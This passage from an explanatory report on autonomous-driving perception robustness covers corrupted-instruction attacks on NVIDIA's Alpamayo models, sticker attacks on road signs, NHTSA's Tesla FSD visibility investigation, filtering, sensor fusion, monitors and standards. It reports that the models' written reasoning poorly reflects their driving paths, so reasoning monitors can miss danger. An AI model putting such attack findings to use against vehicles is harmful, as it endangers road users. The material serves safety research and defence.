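Some newer end-to-end systems also take written instructions. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models turn camera images and a short text into written reasoning and a path for the car. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions on instructions with altered spelling, capitalization or word order but the same meaning, as faulty speech recognition might produce.

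One test corrupted the instruction at random at every step in a closed-loop simulator with 50 recorded scenes. The car strayed clearly further from the reference path than it had with clean text in 72% of the scenes for Alpamayo 1 and 48% for Alpamayo 1.5. On recorded data, a search over many corruptions shifted the path of Alpamayo 1 in 34% of cases and that of Alpamayo 1.5 in 12%. The two tests define success differently, but the simulator's higher rates, reached without any search, are what we would expect if small deviations build up in a closed loop.

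The models' written reasoning was a poor indicator of what the car would do. The path often stayed the same when the reasoning changed a lot, and sometimes changed a lot when the reasoning hardly did. Someone monitoring the reasoning for signs of trouble could therefore miss a dangerous path.

A simple filter put the text in lower case, removed stray symbols and corrected words against a small vocabulary before the text reached the model. For Alpamayo 1, it cut the success rate of attacks on the model's reasoning from 84% to 43%. The filter does not protect against changes to the images.

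### Physical attacks on signs and lane markings

An attacker who can't access a car's software can still change what is on the road. Mohan and colleagues cite earlier work in which altered billboards misled a steering network and printed patches misled lane-detection systems. Other researchers have made networks misread road signs by putting stickers on the signs.

Unlike the adversarial perturbations in most certificates, these attacks change a small part of the image by a large amount, so a guarantee against small changes in Euclidean length does not cover them. The pattern must also work from many distances and angles and in different light, which makes it harder to design than a change to a single image file.

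A sticker that makes a network misread a road sign can produce an error that lasts for many frames. A car travelling at 15 m/s towards a sign 60 m away has it in view for four seconds, or 120 frames at 30 frames per second. Averaging over frames does not remove an error that is present in most of them. Maps and other sensors offer better protection, because a sticker hardly changes the shape that a LiDAR measures and a map can record where a stop sign should be.

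### The US investigation of Tesla's driver assistance

The largest official investigation of a driving system in poor visibility concerns glare, fog and dust, not deliberate attacks. It covers Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and accelerates but requires a person to supervise it, so the cars are not strictly driverless.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crashes, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026 (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA also listed six recent incidents that may be related.

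Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone. With that change, Tesla introduced software to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software did not detect common conditions such as glare, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. NHTSA also found further crashes in similar conditions in Tesla's answers to its questions. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

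Tesla started work on a software update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had installed the update or in which cars. The agency also believes gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting of crashes.

On 2 July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked for the system's detection distances in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The document's contents are not public, so its title alone does not prove that Tesla regretted removing the radar, as Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* points out. NHTSA also asked why Tesla changed a warning about degraded performance from red to yellow and removed its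 sound.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including the one about the radar document. By early December, the agency had neither ordered a recall nor closed the case.

NHTSA's findings concern the limits of camera-only sensing, the detection of poor visibility and the timing of warnings. NHTSA has not blamed the architecture of Tesla's network, but the public record is too incomplete to rule out a role for it, because Tesla has asked NHTSA to keep much of the record confidential. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were fully redacted or contained requests for redaction.

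Reports of other crashes have the same problem. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two cases in which Teslas stood still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged, and Tesla redacted the reasons. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026), published in November, reports further deaths based on similarly redacted records. These reports do not establish that poor visibility or a network's sensitivity caused any of the crashes.

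Poor visibility is also a problem for vehicles with more kinds of sensors. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, whose vehicles carry LiDAR and radar as well as cameras, issued a recall in July 2026 over heavy smoke.

### Filtering over time

Engineers can combine several frames to damp errors that cancel out across them. In the earlier example, a 0.1 m error in one measurement shifted a three-second forecast by 3.1 m. If the predictor instead fits a straight line to the last 11 positions, which span one second, the same error in the latest position shifts the forecast by only 0.17 m. Combining frames also smooths out much of the flicker when a convolutional network changes its label after a one-pixel shift.

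Filtering delays the speed estimate. If the car ahead brakes at 5 m/s², then after one second the slope of the fitted line gives the car's speed half a second earlier, so the estimate is 2.5 m/s too high. A longer filter would remove more noise but respond later to a real emergency. Practical filters adjust the weight they give new measurements, but they must still distinguish noise from real events when measurements change suddenly.

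Filtering does little against errors that last. If glare hides a car for three seconds, the system can predict the car's position for a while from its earlier motion, but it can't detect whether the car has braked.

### Several kinds of sensor

Different sensors can compensate for one another's misses if they fail in different conditions. If a camera and a radar each miss one obstacle in 100, and their failures are unrelated, both miss only one obstacle in 10,000. If the same condition causes both to fail, adding the second sensor reduces misses much less.

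Cameras and LiDAR both use light, so fog and smoke can degrade them together. In their simulated fog, Lambertenghi and colleagues gave a LiDAR point at distance $d$ a chance of survival of

$$e^{-\alpha d},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the thickness of the fog. If half of the points survive at 50 m, only a quarter do at 100 m. Radar uses radio waves, which pass through fog and smoke much better and also give a direct measurement of relative speed. It produces a coarser picture, though, and can pick up misleading reflections from metal objects.

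The way a system combines its sensors also matters. If one network processes all the data together, it may learn to rely on the camera and largely ignore the radar, because the camera is more informative in most training scenes. Separate detectors keep the sensors more independent, but the system needs a rule for what to do when their outputs conflict.

### Detecting degraded input

A driverless vehicle's perception system can produce an empty list of objects when the road is empty or when glare washes out the view. A system that does not distinguish between these cases treats missing information as a clear road, which is a dangerous form of excessive invariance. The vehicle therefore needs a separate estimate of how far and how well its sensors can currently detect objects.

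A warning must also come early enough to be useful. Suppose a car travels at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and the brakes slow the car at 7 m/s². The car travels 45 m before the driver brakes and another 64 m before it stops. At 30 m/s it would cover that 109 m in 3.6 seconds, so the warning has to come at least 3.6 seconds before the car would reach a stopped vehicle. The warnings that NHTSA described as coming immediately before the crash were far too late for the driver to stop.

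A fully driverless car has no driver to warn, so it has to slow down enough to stop within the distance its sensors still cover, or pull over.

### Independent monitors

A monitor checks the main system and can override it. The simplest kind measures the distance and closing speed of whatever is ahead and brakes if a collision is near. The monitor helps most if it uses a different sensor and different software, because a network trained on the same data is likely to fail on the same inputs as the main network.

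Neural networks used as monitors can also be sensitive to small changes in input. In *SECURE*, Wang, Wang and Lai (2026) examined a network that estimates the probability of an accident in each frame of dashcam video. Small perturbations of the input considerably changed its estimates and internal states. They trained it further with penalties for such changes and for departures from the original network's output, which made it more stable and improved its results on unperturbed video. The adversarial perturbations used in training were small, so the result may not carry over to heavy rain or glare.

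Monitors can also brake the car for no reason. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so one false alarm in a million checks would brake the car about once every 28 hours. Requiring an alarm to persist for several checks prevents braking for brief errors, but a reflection from a bridge can last that long too. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026) concerns 32 reports of false automatic braking in Freightliner and Western Star trucks from the 2017 to 2022 model years.

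### What rules and standards require

Vehicle rules address robustness mainly through behavioural tests and documented safety arguments. None of the main rules limits a neural network's gain or Lipschitz constant, requires a certified radius, or prescribes an architecture.

The most concrete US requirement is NHTSA's 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking in new cars. In its tests, a car must brake for vehicles and for pedestrians, including pedestrians in the dark, but must not brake hard for a steel plate on the road or when it passes between two parked cars. The car must also detect when something blocks a sensor and tell the driver. However, NHTSA does not run the tests in rain, fog or smoke, so a car can pass without showing that it works in the conditions at issue in the Tesla investigation.

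For other automated driving functions, NHTSA relies largely on crash reports and its power to investigate defects. It can act on a failure without knowing which part of a network caused it, but usually only after crashes have happened.

International standards call for manufacturers to look for such failures in advance. ISO 26262 deals with hazards from faulty electronics and software. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is inadequate, for example when glare blinds a camera. The manufacturer has to identify the conditions that trigger such hazards, test for them and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, applies similar reasoning to machine learning and includes robustness among the properties a manufacturer may need to demonstrate. These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

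UN Regulation 171 sets binding rules for driver-assistance systems in the countries that apply it, including EU members. It requires manufacturers to document a system's limits and how it behaves when it reaches them. Outsiders can't always check that evidence, and Popa reports that the Dutch authority's file on Tesla's system is sealed.
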